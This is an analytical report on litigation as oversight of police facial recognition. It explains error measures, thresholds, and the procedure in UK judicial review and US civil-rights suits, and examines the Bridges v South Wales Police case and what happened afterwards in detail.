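# Litigation as oversight of deployed AI: police facial recognition cases and what followed

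## How police facial recognition makes errors, and how a case reaches court

Police facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person's face with stored pictures of known people and reports the most similar ones. Police use it on the street to find wanted people in a crowd, and at a desk to identify people from CCTV. Its mistakes have led officers to stop people it confused with somebody on a police list and, in the United States, to arrest people for crimes that someone else committed. Some of those people went to court, as did others who had not been misidentified but objected to police scanning them at all. In 2019, a court ruled on the first challenge to police use of the technology, which concerned cameras in Cardiff.

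Lawsuits are one way to oversee police facial recognition, alongside audits and regulators, but they are rather haphazard. A court can demand explanations from a police force only on the points a claim raises, and only after someone has found out enough to sue. Which errors reach a judge depends partly on how the software works and partly on the rules for bringing a claim.

### From photograph to alert

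The software measures the facial features in the police's stored photographs of known people and turns each set of measurements into numbers, called a template. When a new picture comes in from a street camera or an officer's file, the software isolates each face it detects and makes a template from it in the same way. It compares the new template with the stored ones and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score exceeds a set threshold, the software reports a possible match. The Court of Appeal described these steps in the Cardiff case, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), and nobody in the case disputed the description.

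The manufacturer generally suggests a threshold, but most systems let the police change it to whatever they like. Lowering it produces more false alerts, in which the software reports a match between two different people, while raising it causes the software to miss more of the people the police are looking for. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, measured this trade-off in a product for street use in its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The testers had video of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff, with nearly 4,000 walks in total. With the volunteers' own photographs in the database, the software recognised them on 93.8% of their walks at a threshold of 45 and on 86.7% at 60. The testers then removed those photographs, so that any match had to be wrong, and counted 48 false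 alerts at 45 and two at 60. Each product has its own scale, so nobody can usefully compare a 60 on this system with a 0.64 on another.

After the software reports a match, a police officer compares the two pictures. In Cardiff, an operator who thought the match was right could alert nearby colleagues, who might speak to the person, search them or arrest them; otherwise the operator took no further action. The Home Office describes a similar process for searches of stored photographs, in which trained operators make their own decision on the software's suggestions and an investigating officer then follows up. A wrongful stop or arrest therefore normally takes two mistakes, one by the software and one by a person. Laboratory tests measure only the software's mistakes. The National Physical Laboratory explicitly excluded operators' judgement from its evaluation, so its figures do not show how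 often officers catch a false match.

### Live scanning and searches after the event

In live facial recognition, police scan the faces of passers-by in real time and compare them with a watchlist, a set of images loaded for that deployment. South Wales Police's watchlists contained 400 to 800 people, including people wanted on warrants, suspects, missing persons and people of possible interest for intelligence. When a face matched nobody, the system immediately deleted its biometric template. The police suspected almost none of the people they scanned. The Court of Appeal thought it reasonable to suppose that many of them did not know they were being scanned, which makes litigation less likely because people seldom sue over something they never noticed.

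Retrospective facial recognition starts from a picture taken earlier, usually a still from CCTV. An officer submits this probe image, and the software ranks the photographs in a database by how closely they resemble it. The officer can choose how many candidates to see. A minimum similarity score, or threshold, is optional. Without one, the search returns the closest matches even if the database holds no picture of the culprit, in which case every candidate is the wrong person.

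The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes tests of the search software in the UK's Police National Database against about 180,000 custody photographs. When the database contained the person in the probe image, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people whose photographs it had left out.

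| Threshold | Right person returned, when in the database | Wrong person returned, when the right one is absent |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

An investigator cannot tell which of the two right-hand columns applies to a given search, because that depends on whether the culprit is in the database, which is most of what the search is meant to find out. The table is also probably near the best case, because the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and stills from a shop camera often are not.

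A false alert in the street affects a passer-by, but a false match in a database search can implicate someone who was never near the scene, because their picture was on file. American police search arrest photographs and, in some places, driving-licence photographs, so that person may never have had any dealings with the police.

For this reason, police rules commonly treat a search result as an investigative lead, which officers may follow up but may not treat as an identification. The weak point is the follow-up, which can be a photo line-up built around the search result. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in support of a woman suing a Detroit officer over her arrest, describes such a line-up. The software had picked her out because she resembled the culprit. An officer then placed her picture among five others chosen by hand, which necessarily looked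 less like the culprit, and a witness chose her. The brief is advocacy, but it seems right that a witness who picks the lookalike adds little to the software's result, whatever the software's error rate.

### Counting the errors

Much of the argument over accuracy comes from people dividing the same false alerts by different totals. The measures that matter are these:

- False-alert share = false alerts ÷ all alerts
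- False-alert rate = false alerts ÷ all faces scanned
- False reject rate = people on the watchlist who pass without an alert ÷ all people on the watchlist who pass

Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera and five of them are on the watchlist. The software produces twelve alerts, of which four are correct and eight are false, and it misses one person on the list. The false-alert rate is 8 ÷ 10,000, or 0.08%. The false-alert share is 8 ÷ 12, or 67%. The false reject rate is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. The system is wrong about fewer than one passer-by in a thousand, but two out of three alerts are false because only five of the 10,000 people were on the watchlist.

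If the same crowd included 50 people from the watchlist, the software would find 40 of them and still produce about eight false alerts. The share of alerts that are false would drop to 17%, even though the software had not improved.

A British Transport Police pilot scanned over 330,000 faces and produced no correct alerts and one false one, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a campaign group's notice of a newspaper story. About 0.0003% of the faces scanned triggered a false alert (the false-alert rate), and 100% of the alerts were false (the false-alert share). London's Metropolitan Police reported the same rate from more than three million faces, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, but its alerts were much more useful. The first four deployments in the force's *MPS LFR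 Deployments 2026* (2026) produced 33 alerts from about 61,000 faces, and the force classed none as false. A police force that quotes the rate and a campaigner who quotes the share can both be telling the truth. The rate helps a passer-by judge the risk of a wrongful stop, and the share helps an officer decide how far to trust an alert.

Judges have not always distinguished error rates per alert from error rates per face. The Court of Appeal defined the "false alarm rate" as "the percentage of incorrect matches identified by the software", which could mean a percentage of alerts or of faces. The National Physical Laboratory divides false alerts by the number of people who are not on the watchlist. Those people make up nearly all of a crowd, so its figure is almost the same as the false-alert rate, which divides by all faces.

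A false reject rate is harder to measure because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past a police van undetected, so testers need volunteers.

Even a properly defined false-alert rate means little without the threshold and the length of the watchlist. Other things equal, a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts. The London deployments of January 2026 used lists of about 16,800 images, at least twenty times as long as the usual list in South Wales. The College of Policing, which writes professional guidance for British police, suggests a false-alert rate below 1 in 1,000 in most circumstances. The National Physical Laboratory estimates a rate of 1 in 5,700 for the product it tested in 2026, with a threshold of 55 and a list of 18,000. But the laboratory scaled that estimate down from a test with a list of 180,000, in which three volunteers set off all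 seven false alerts, so it indicates little more than the order of magnitude. False alerts also cluster on particular faces and, at lower thresholds, on particular groups, especially Black women.

### Judicial review in England and Wales

A person who objects to how a British police force uses facial recognition will usually bring a claim for judicial review, which asks a court whether a public body acted lawfully. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025* (2025) sets out the procedure. The claimant needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter, which an organisation with real expertise may have even if the policy does not affect it directly. A claimant who relies on human rights must meet the narrower test of being a "victim" of the act. A person can bring a claim without having been falsely matched, as the claimant in Cardiff did when he complained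 that the cameras had captured his image.

Claimants must also start their case promptly, and no later than three months after the grounds first arose. If they are challenging a decision, time runs from the day the public body made it, even if they heard of it later. A judge can extend the limit for someone who acted quickly after finding out. The claimant then needs the court's permission to continue. Judges generally refuse it if another adequate remedy exists or if the dispute has become academic, for instance because the public body has agreed to reconsider.

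The court decides whether the police used their powers lawfully and leaves them to judge whether the policy is wise. Because of this limited role, witnesses nearly always give evidence in writing, and cross-examination is exceptional. The parties also don't have to hand over documents through disclosure, as is routine in other English civil cases, unless the judge orders it. Instead, a public body has a duty of candour, which requires it to put the relevant facts before the court, including those that hurt its case, "with all the cards face upwards on the table". The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary call this duty "self policing", and the claimant depends a good deal on the defendant's lawyers to look for and produce documents that hurt the defendant's case.

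The procedure's rules on expert evidence are the least suited to facial recognition cases. Judges admit expert evidence only when they reasonably need it to resolve the case. A claimant may call an expert to show that a decision rested on a serious technical error, but the error must be incontrovertible once the expert has explained it. If another qualified expert rationally disagrees, that reason for admitting the evidence no longer applies. Qualified people do disagree about whether a system is biased at a given threshold, particularly when there are only a few false alerts to count. If the judge cannot resolve a conflict in the written evidence, the court treats the fact as not proved, which counts against the side that had to prove it.

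Claimants can more easily challenge the preparation for a deployment and the rules governing it. UK data protection law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In a DPIA, the police force describes what it will do with the data, assesses the risks to the people concerned and sets out its safeguards. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to consider how a policy affects people of different races, sexes and other protected groups, and to investigate if necessary, but it does not require them to reach any particular result.

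Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to respect for private life. A public body may interfere with that right only "in accordance with the law". This requires both a legal power and published rules that let people foresee how officials may use it and prevent officials from using it arbitrarily. For a camera van, the obvious questions are whom the police may put on the watchlist and where they may park. The interference must also be proportionate to its purpose.

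None of these tests depends directly on an error rate. The equality duty comes closest, because a police force that has never checked whether its software makes more errors on some groups will struggle to show that it considered those groups.

A claimant who wins may get a quashing order, which strips a decision of legal effect, or an order requiring or forbidding the police to do something. Often the result is only a declaration that the police acted unlawfully. Nobody can enforce a declaration, although the courts expect public bodies to comply. The court can award damages only alongside another remedy, and only if the claimant could have won them in an ordinary action. It must normally refuse any remedy if the outcome for the claimant would very likely have been much the same without the unlawful conduct.

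### Damages suits in the United States

Most of the American cases begin with an arrest. Section 1983 of title 42 of the US Code allows people to sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights, and the Fourth Amendment forbids arrest without probable cause. An officer has probable cause when the facts known at the time would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect had committed a crime. This standard is far lower than proof, so an officer can lawfully arrest an innocent person. Showing that the software was wrong is therefore not enough to prove a false arrest, because the officer may have had other evidence. In the suit that the ACLU supported, the officer accepted that a search result alone cannot establish probable cause, so the parties argued about the line-up instead. If a judge had signed a warrant, the plaintiff usually also has to show that the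 officer knowingly or recklessly misled the judge about something that mattered to the decision.

An officer who lacked probable cause may still not have to pay damages. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless they broke a clearly established right, which in practice means that earlier decisions had already made it plain that the conduct was unlawful. Few such decisions exist for new technology. Since *Pearson v. Callahan*, a 2009 Supreme Court ruling, judges may consider immunity first and dismiss a case without deciding whether the arrest was lawful, which leaves the same defence available to the next officer. The ACLU urged the court to decide probable cause first for roughly this reason.

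Under the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Monell v. Department of Social Services*, a plaintiff suing a city must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation, not merely that the city employs the officer. A failure to train officers can count as a policy if the city was deliberately indifferent to the risk of such violations. These claims are hard to prove, but cities have no qualified immunity, and the claims make the department's rules and training part of the case, along with one officer's conduct.

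It also widens discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. American plaintiffs are much better placed here than British claimants, who have to rely on the defendant's candour. The entry for *Williams v. City of Detroit* in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of civil rights cases, shows some of the work involved. Robert Williams sued a detective, the police chief and the city in April 2021, claiming among other things that the city had failed to train its officers in the software's weaknesses. A year later his lawyers asked the court to compel the city to produce documents and answers, and a magistrate judge did so in June 2022. The lawyers also questioned the detective and the chief under oath. Disputes over evidence continued into 2023.

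The case settled in June 2024. A settlement can give a plaintiff money and policy changes that a judge might never have ordered. But it leaves no ruling on whether the arrest was lawful, so it doesn't help the next plaintiff show that the right was clearly established. When the ACLU filed its brief in December 2024, it knew of three suits over mistaken facial recognition matches that had completed discovery, and all three had settled.

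Many people never file a complaint because they don't know that software gave police their name and blame the witness or bad luck instead. The brief cites the *Washington Post*, which obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations in 15 states and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the facial recognition search.

### Audits and regulators

An audit, a systematic examination of a system or its records, can start without an injured person, and the terms of its commission determine what the auditors see. When the Home Office had the police database software tested, the testers could run thousands of searches at any threshold they chose, which no judge in a judicial review will do, but they did not examine any arrests.

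A regulator is a public body with a continuing statutory duty to supervise, and it can act on a complaint, a news story or its own initiative. The Information Commissioner, who enforces UK data protection law, can demand information, inspect premises and order an organisation to stop processing data, but only within that field of law. After the test of the database software showed racial differences in false matches, the Commissioner's office pressed ministers for "urgent clarity", as Quinn reported in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. The government asked the police inspectorate to conduct an inspection, according to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. Regulators can also take part in court cases as interveners, who are not parties but are allowed to argue a point, as the Information Commissioner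 and the Surveillance Camera Commissioner did in the Cardiff case.

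## Cardiff, 2017 to 2020: the Bridges case

South Wales Police first scanned a crowd with live facial recognition at the end of May 2017, shortly before Cardiff hosted the Champions League final. The Home Office had paid the force to try out the technology ahead of any national use, and the force had licensed NeoFace Watch from the Japanese company NEC. Over the next two years it deployed the system about 50 times, including at rugby internationals, pop concerts and an Elvis Presley festival. In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, Haddon-Cave and Swift (2019), the two High Court judges who first examined the police trial, thought the system might have scanned around 500,000 faces. That figure is an estimate, because the force did not routinely record how many people it scanned, and it counts someone who walked past twice as two faces.

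Some watchlists were longer than the usual 400 to 800 people. In *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition*, Davies, Innes and Dawson (2018) of Cardiff University put the list for the football final at about 1,200 images. The Home Office had made the evaluation a condition of its grant.

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lived in Cardiff, objected to two of the deployments. On 21 December 2017 police parked a marked van in Queen Street, a busy shopping street, and ran the cameras from eight in the morning until four in the afternoon. Their watchlist held 919 people: one suspect in a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants, and 536 other suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. The software produced ten alerts, eight of them correct, and police arrested two people. Officers took no action on one of the two false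 alerts, which suggests they approached someone over the other. Bridges said he was within ten feet of the van before he had any warning that it was scanning faces.

On 27 March 2018 police pointed the cameras at the entrance to a defence industry exhibition at Cardiff's Motorpoint Arena. In earlier years protesters had caused damage there and made hoax bomb calls. The watchlists listed six people arrested at the previous year's event, 347 people wanted on warrants and 161 suspects. The software produced one alert, which correctly identified a woman with a conviction for a false bomb report. Officers told the commander that she was there but took no further action. Bridges was among the protesters outside.

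Neither deployment harmed Bridges in any obvious way. The police were not looking for him, and no officer spoke to him. He could not prove that the cameras had captured his face, because the force deleted its footage after 31 days, well within the three months that claimants have to go to court. The force accepted his account so that the judges could decide the legal questions. The judges said that standing near the cameras would have been enough to bring the claim anyway. This helps later claimants, because a force that deletes its footage on time could otherwise argue that nobody can prove they were scanned.

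### The published error figures

Bridges filed his claim in October 2018 with the support of the campaign group Liberty. The press had already reported that May that 2,297 of the 2,470 alerts at the football final were false, which is 93%, though most reports printed 92%. Fortune (2018) credited the numbers to *Wired*, which had obtained them through a freedom-of-information request, while Statewatch's *92% false positive rate for police facial recognition system* (2018) took them from the force's website. The chief constable, Matt Jukes, said that officers "did not take action" and had wrongly arrested nobody, according to BBC News' *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League*.

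Big Brother Watch then published totals for the trial up to March 2018, which it had also obtained by a freedom-of-information request. Silicon Republic's *UK police facial-recognition tools incorrect in more than 90pc of cases* reported that 2,451 of 2,685 alerts were false, or 91%, and The Herald added that the 234 correct ones had led to 110 interventions and 15 arrests. Most of these alerts came from the football final. Without it, 154 of the remaining 215 alerts were false, or 72%, which is still a large majority but well below the headline figure.

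Big Brother Watch's *“Dangerous and inaccurate” police facial recognition exposed* (2018) also revealed that the force was storing pictures of more than 2,400 people it had wrongly matched. It kept the pictures for a year, without those people's knowledge. By the time the case came to court, the force's limit for keeping such pictures was 24 hours.

Some of the improvement after the final came from a new version of NEC's algorithm, which the force began using in October 2017. Davies and colleagues found that operators had confirmed 3% of the old version's alerts as correct and 26% of the new version's. Both percentages are approximate because operators had left about a quarter of each version's alerts without a clear outcome. The sources also disagree about how many of the old version's alerts were correct. The researchers could confirm 94 across the deployments for which they had complete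 data, while the force counted 173 at the football final alone.

All these percentages are shares of alerts. None of the publications gave the rate of false alerts per person scanned, which the force's own operating procedure said should not exceed 1 in 1,000. The force did not routinely count the people scanned, so officers probably could not have checked whether they were meeting this limit, although NEC had a tool for counting faces.

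The lawsuit added little to this picture of overall accuracy, but it revealed how the force chose its watchlists and locations, what it had written in its internal assessments, how its alerts broke down by sex and race, and how much NEC was willing to disclose about its software. The force published its operating procedures in November 2018, the month after Bridges filed his claim. The claim may have led the force to publish sooner, though the judgments do not give the force's reasons.

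### The High Court dismisses the claim

The High Court heard the claim over three days in May 2019. The lawyers told the judges that no court in the world had considered the technology. Both sides wanted early guidance, and the judges praised them for their cooperation.

Bridges lost on every ground, but the judges accepted several of his arguments. Haddon-Cave and Swift held that Article 8 applied to everyone the cameras scanned, even if the system deleted the data at once. The police had argued that nobody can expect privacy from cameras in a public street, and that a near-instant comparison which no human sees is too slight to interfere with private life. The judges replied that taking a fingerprint is an interference because it identifies a person precisely, even though anyone who looks at the person's hand can see the fingerprint. They added that measuring a face to compare it with a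 list goes well beyond taking a photograph.

The judges also held that a passer-by's template is personal data even though the police never learn the person's name, because it singles that person out. Processing it counts as "sensitive processing" under the Data Protection Act 2018, which the police may do only if it is strictly necessary. The police had argued that this protection covered only people on the watchlist, a few hundred at a time. The appeal did not change these rulings.

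The claim failed because the judges thought the existing law adequate. They held that the police needed no new statute because the common law gives officers a duty to prevent and detect crime and the powers to carry it out. The Data Protection Act, the government's Surveillance Camera Code of Practice and the force's own policies governed those powers, and the judges found that together these rules made the use of the cameras sufficiently foreseeable. The force's policies were still provisional, but the judges did not treat the likelihood of later improvements as evidence that they were deficient.

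They also found the two deployments proportionate. The police had used the cameras openly, for a few hours, in a small area, and had found people they had reason to look for. Nobody except Bridges had complained. Over the whole trial, the system had led to 37 arrests or other disposals of people the force could not find by existing methods.

The judges accepted the force's data protection impact assessment (DPIA), saying that a court should not second-guess a conscientious one. They were least impressed by the claim under the public sector equality duty. Bridges had no firm evidence that the software was biased, and they saw "an air of unreality" in his complaint that the force had not investigated the possibility.

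### Who may be on the list, and where the cameras may go

Bridges appealed on five grounds. On 11 August 2020, the Court of Appeal unanimously upheld three of them and rejected two. The most important ground was whether the police had acted in accordance with the law. The judges accepted much of the High Court's reasoning on this ground but reached a different conclusion.

Everyone agreed that a more intrusive power needs more precise rules, so the answer depended partly on what the cameras resembled. The police compared them with CCTV, while Bridges compared them with the storage of fingerprints and DNA from people who had never been convicted, which the European Court of Human Rights had condemned in *S v United Kingdom*. The Court of Appeal placed them somewhere between the two. The technology was new, it processed sensitive data automatically, and nearly everyone it scanned was of no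 interest to the police.

The judges found that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

On the question of who could be put on a watchlist, the force had named several groups in an early privacy assessment. Most had a definition that an outsider could check, such as people wanted on a warrant. The last group was "other persons where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone of interest to the police. The force left this group out of its later DPIA, so its documents were inconsistent about whether officers could list people for intelligence purposes. The High Court had seen no reasonable ground for complaint on this point and had added that Bridges could not complain about watchlists anyway, because he was not on one. The appeal judges treated the contents of the list as part of the rules governing the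 cameras, which affected everyone who walked past.

The force had even less of an answer to the "where" question. Its DPIA stated that it deployed at all types of event, from music and sport to indoor arenas. The judges objected that this described past deployments without limiting future ones. The force could, for example, have required reasonable grounds for thinking that people on the watchlist would be present. In practice, according to the evidence in the High Court, it generally chose places where it could scan as many faces as possible. The judges added that a good answer to the "who" question might often settle the "where" question too, since the police would go where they expected to find the people on their list.

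The judges demanded clarity but were fairly relaxed about everything else. They did not require an Act of Parliament or a national code. A force's own policy could count as law for this purpose if the force published it and it limited officers' discretion enough. The judges declined to draft such a policy, but they hoped it would require the immediate deletion of unmatched faces rather than just describe it as a feature of the system. A force could therefore seemingly pass the test with a long list of categories and a wide choice of places, as long as it defined them.

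The court left several larger questions undecided. Bridges's barrister asked the judges to imagine the country's CCTV network linked to the software, so that police could follow a person's movements from town to town, but they refused to rule on hypothetical cases. The Information Commissioner intervened and argued that the scanning had no clear basis in law under the Data Protection Act and was not "strictly necessary". This was a serious argument from an expert regulator, but the judges would not consider it because Bridges had not put it in his grounds of appeal.

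### One man's privacy against the public's benefit

The judges found that the scanning was not in accordance with the law, so they did not need to consider whether it was proportionate. They did so because the parties had argued the point fully, and they ruled against Bridges on it.

The High Court had weighed the public benefits of the deployments against the effect on Bridges alone. He argued that it should have counted the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The Court of Appeal replied that he had framed his claim as a complaint about the use of the cameras against him on two occasions, so the relevant effect was the effect on him. It accepted that if someone challenged a general policy, a court might have to consider everyone the policy affected.

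The judges also gave a broader reason, that proportionality is "not a question of simple multiplication". They considered the effect on each other passer-by as negligible as the effect on Bridges, and said that a negligible effect does not carry more weight because many people experience it.

This is the least convincing part of the judgment. The public's benefit is a sum of small benefits to many people, and a comparison that adds up the benefits but not the harms will nearly always favour the police. The judges were right that no formula converts 500,000 scans into a quantity of harm. But scanning a crowd can have effects that no single scan has, such as discouraging people from going to a demonstration. Bridges originally complained of interference with freedom of expression and assembly, but he withdrew that part of the claim. The judges therefore never considered it, although one of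 the two deployments took place at a protest.

### The assessment and the policy document

South Wales Police had written a privacy impact assessment under the old law and revised it as a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) after the Data Protection Act 2018 came into force. The version before the High Court was 5.4, from October 2018. On appeal, the parties disputed whether the DPIA was good enough.

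The Court of Appeal thought some of the criticism unfair. The force had recognised that the cameras might intrude on privacy, had discussed Article 8, and had said openly that it meant to process as many people as possible. But it had written the DPIA on the assumption that its use of the cameras would comply with Article 8. That assumption was wrong, because the judges had found the rules on "who" and "where" too loose. The force had not assessed the risk from officers' excessive discretion or proposed ways to reduce it, both of which section 64 of the Act required.

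The finding against the force's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) followed almost automatically from the ruling on the rules, because the DPIA rested on a mistake of law that two High Court judges had also made. An assessor looking for practical weaknesses would probably have started with the Information Commissioner's complaints that the force had not dealt adequately with the consequences of false alerts for innocent people, or with possible racial and gender bias. The judges set those complaints aside because they were not among the two errors named in Bridges's ground of appeal. The judgment therefore gives other police forces little help in assessing the risk of misidentification in a DPIA.

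Bridges also challenged the force's "appropriate policy document". Any police force that carries out sensitive processing must have one, explaining how it complies with the data protection principles and how long it keeps data. The High Court had found the document brief and lacking in detail, and had doubted that it met the standard, but left the force to reconsider it once the Information Commissioner had issued guidance. Bridges argued that the court should have decided whether the document met the standard.

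The Court of Appeal rejected this ground, largely because of timing. Both deployments took place before the 2018 Act introduced the requirement, so the document could matter only for future use. The Commissioner had considered it barely sufficient. She published her guidance in November 2019, and the force revised the document. The High Court had been entitled to leave the question open, so neither court ruled that the original document was adequate.

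### The duty to find out

On the last ground, Bridges argued that facial recognition software is sometimes biased by race or sex, and that the police had never properly checked whether theirs, NeoFace Watch, was. He did not allege that it was. The force had written an equality impact assessment in April 2017, before its trial of the software began. It found nothing in the assessment that it thought worth investigating, and did not write another.

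The High Court had counted the lack of evidence of bias against Bridges. The Court of Appeal said that this "put the cart before the horse", because the duty exists so that public bodies do not overlook such problems. They must take reasonable steps to find out a policy's effects. The duty lasts as long as the policy does, and public bodies cannot delegate it. The judges traced it to the inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, which found institutional racism in the police. The police were only trialling the technology, but the judges thought that a trial is, if anything, when a public body most needs to gather this information.

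In their defence, the police cited the officer who checks every alert. The High Court had called this check an important failsafe, but the appeal judges gave it little weight. The equality duty concerns how a public body makes a decision, so catching errors afterwards does not satisfy it. People also make mistakes, especially when identifying strangers, which is why English judges have to warn juries about identification evidence. Rejecting false alerts also does not show the force whether its software produces more of them for some groups.

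Figures that the Caerphilly Observer later reported suggest that the judges were right to be cautious. At the 2017 football final, more than 2,000 false alerts led to five interventions. In 2018, 88 false alerts led to 21 interventions, and in 2019, 59 led to 21. The proportion leading to an intervention rose from well under 1% to 24% and then 36%. Operators may have come to trust the software as it improved, and the remaining false alerts may have been closer lookalikes, which are harder to reject. An intervention can be no more than a short conversation, but if these figures are right, the operators' check stopped a smaller proportion of mistakes as the software made fewer of them.

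### What the officer's figures could not show

The force's main evidence on bias came from one of its own officers, PC Dominic Edgell, who reviewed 290 alerts from after the football final until June 2018. Of these, 82 were correct and 208 (72%) were false, the same false-alert share as in the published totals excluding the final.

| | Alerts | Correct | False | False-alert share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
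| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |
| All | 290 | 82 | 208 | 72% |

Edgell attributed the higher share for women to two women on the watchlists whose faces were so generic that the software kept matching other people to them. The industry calls such a person a "lamb". The explanation is plausible, but the judgment says only that "a number" of the false alerts came from these two faces. To explain the whole gap between the women's share and the men's 66%, the two faces would have had to account for about 49 of the 84 false alerts for women.

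The 82% is not proof of bias against women either. If few of the women on the watchlists went near the cameras, the share would be high even with software that treated both sexes equally.

Edgell reported that 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones involved people he classed as "white north European", and concluded that he had seen no racial bias. The Court of Appeal did not accept this, because the system had deleted the data of people who walked past without setting off an alert, so he did not know how many of them there were of each race.

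An invented crowd shows why this matters. Of 208 false alerts, 98.5% is 205, which leaves three for everyone who was not white. Suppose that the cameras scanned 100,000 people to produce them. The false-alert rate for each group then depends on a number that nobody recorded:

| Passers-by who were not white | False-alert rate, white people | False-alert rate, others | Others' rate compared with white people's |
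|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 205 ÷ 99,500 = 0.21% | 3 ÷ 500 = 0.60% | about three times as high |
| 1,442 | 205 ÷ 98,558 = 0.21% | 3 ÷ 1,442 = 0.21% | the same |
| 5,000 | 205 ÷ 95,000 = 0.22% | 3 ÷ 5,000 = 0.06% | about a quarter as high |

The 208 alerts are consistent with serious bias against people who are not white, with no bias, and with bias against white people. Even with the missing number, three false alerts would be too few to support a firm conclusion, because one more or one fewer would change the rate by a third.

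The count of three may also be wrong. Davies and colleagues found that, excluding the football final, the system had matched 17 people from Black or minority ethnic backgrounds up to March 2018. Edgell's percentages imply about five, counting both correct and false alerts, over a period that ran three months longer. Edgell and the Davies team may have classified people differently. The judges did not discuss the discrepancy.

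The police said they could not supply the missing number because deleting unmatched faces was a privacy safeguard. The judges accepted this. They had called the deletion crucial to the scheme, so they could hardly ask the force to stop it. But deleting the faces only rules out measuring bias from ordinary deployments. Testers can use volunteers whose race and sex they know, as later laboratory tests of NEC's software did, and they don't have to keep anyone else's data.

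### The training data that NEC kept secret

The other evidence on bias came from two experts who had seen very different amounts of the relevant material. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, gave evidence for Bridges. He explained that developers train facial recognition software on a large collection of faces, and that if some groups are badly represented in it, the software may produce more false alerts or miss more matches for those groups. The police did not appear to know what was in NEC's collection, so in his view they would find it difficult to say whether the software was biased.

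The police answered with a statement from Paul Roberts, head of facial recognition products at an NEC subsidiary. He said Jain had described facial recognition software in general, and parts of the description did not fit NeoFace Watch. He said NEC had trained it on roughly equal numbers of men and women, and on a wide range of ethnicities from different regions of the world. He would not disclose the exact make-up, size or sources of the training data, which he said were commercially sensitive.

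Jain replied that these assurances were not enough to rule out bias. He conceded that he could not say whether the South Wales system discriminated, because he had no access to the collection either. He also criticised Edgell's review, arguing that a proper study would compare the software's similarity scores for men and women whether or not they had set off an alert.

The Court of Appeal refused to decide between the two men, saying that resolving a technical disagreement was not its role in a judicial review, and still less on appeal. This would usually have hurt Bridges, but he did not need to prove that the software was biased. The equality duty required the police to investigate, and they had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. They had obtained Roberts's statement only because Bridges sued.

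The judges thought NEC's wish to keep its data secret might be understandable, but said that it did not enable a public body to meet its own duty. A supplier may keep its methods secret, but a police force buying its software then has to find some other way to check the product or risk breaking the law by using it.

Testers can detect bias in the software without details of its training data, by running it on known faces and counting its errors. The judges seem to have assumed that nobody could test it without those details, but training data is more useful for explaining a bias than for finding one. Neither Davies and colleagues nor the police had access to the workings of the algorithm, but the researchers still ran a small field trial of how often it recognised people on the list. By what they called a very rudimentary measure, it did so at least 76% of the time. A larger trial with a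 suitable mix of volunteers could have looked at race and sex. The court left room for such a trial by mentioning independent verification, but it did not specify how many faces to test, what threshold to use, or how large a difference between groups would be unacceptable.

### The declaration and what followed

Bridges originally asked for damages as well as declarations. By the end, both sides agreed that a declaration would be enough but disagreed about its wording, and the judges chose the version the police proposed. It states that the force's use of live facial recognition on the two dates "and on an ongoing basis" was not in accordance with the law, that its DPIA therefore failed to comply with section 64, and that the force had not met the equality duty.

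The court did not order the police to stop using the cameras, to test the software or to rewrite their policies, and it awarded Bridges no money. It did not find that the software was biased, and noted that there was no clear evidence of bias. The force decided not to appeal, according to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020). Since the judges had found the deployments proportionate, the force could expect to resume them once it had better rules and had checked its software.

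It did so in 2023. On 5 April the force said an independent evaluation of data from further trials had found no problem of bias or discrimination in its use of the cameras, as ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023) reported. This was the investigation the judges had said was missing. ITV's headline quoted the finding as "no risk of bias", but no evaluation could establish that, because the errors depend on the threshold and the watchlist as well as the software.

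It is unclear how much the judgment contributed to the interruption. The force deployed the cameras only once in 2020 and 2021, which Biometric Update (2025) attributes to the pandemic. Biometric Update also reports that false alerts had fallen to zero by 2022 and that the force now uses a newer NEC algorithm. The software would probably have improved without the case, since NEC had already replaced the original version in 2017, a year before Bridges sued.

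The case did not reduce the force's scanning for long. In 2025 it installed what it called semi-permanent cameras across Cardiff city centre, which scanned 160,000 faces and led to no arrests, according to Big Brother Watch's campaign notice *Facial recognition in your city centre* (2025). That is almost a third of the number scanned in all 50 deployments of the original trial. The installation was somewhat closer to the linked camera network that the appeal judges had declined to consider because it was hypothetical.

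The police have become franker in some of their paperwork. South Wales Police and Gwent Police, a neighbouring force, have a joint 75-page DPIA, apparently for searches of stored photographs. In it they class facial recognition as "invisible processing", meaning that the people concerned may not know it is happening.

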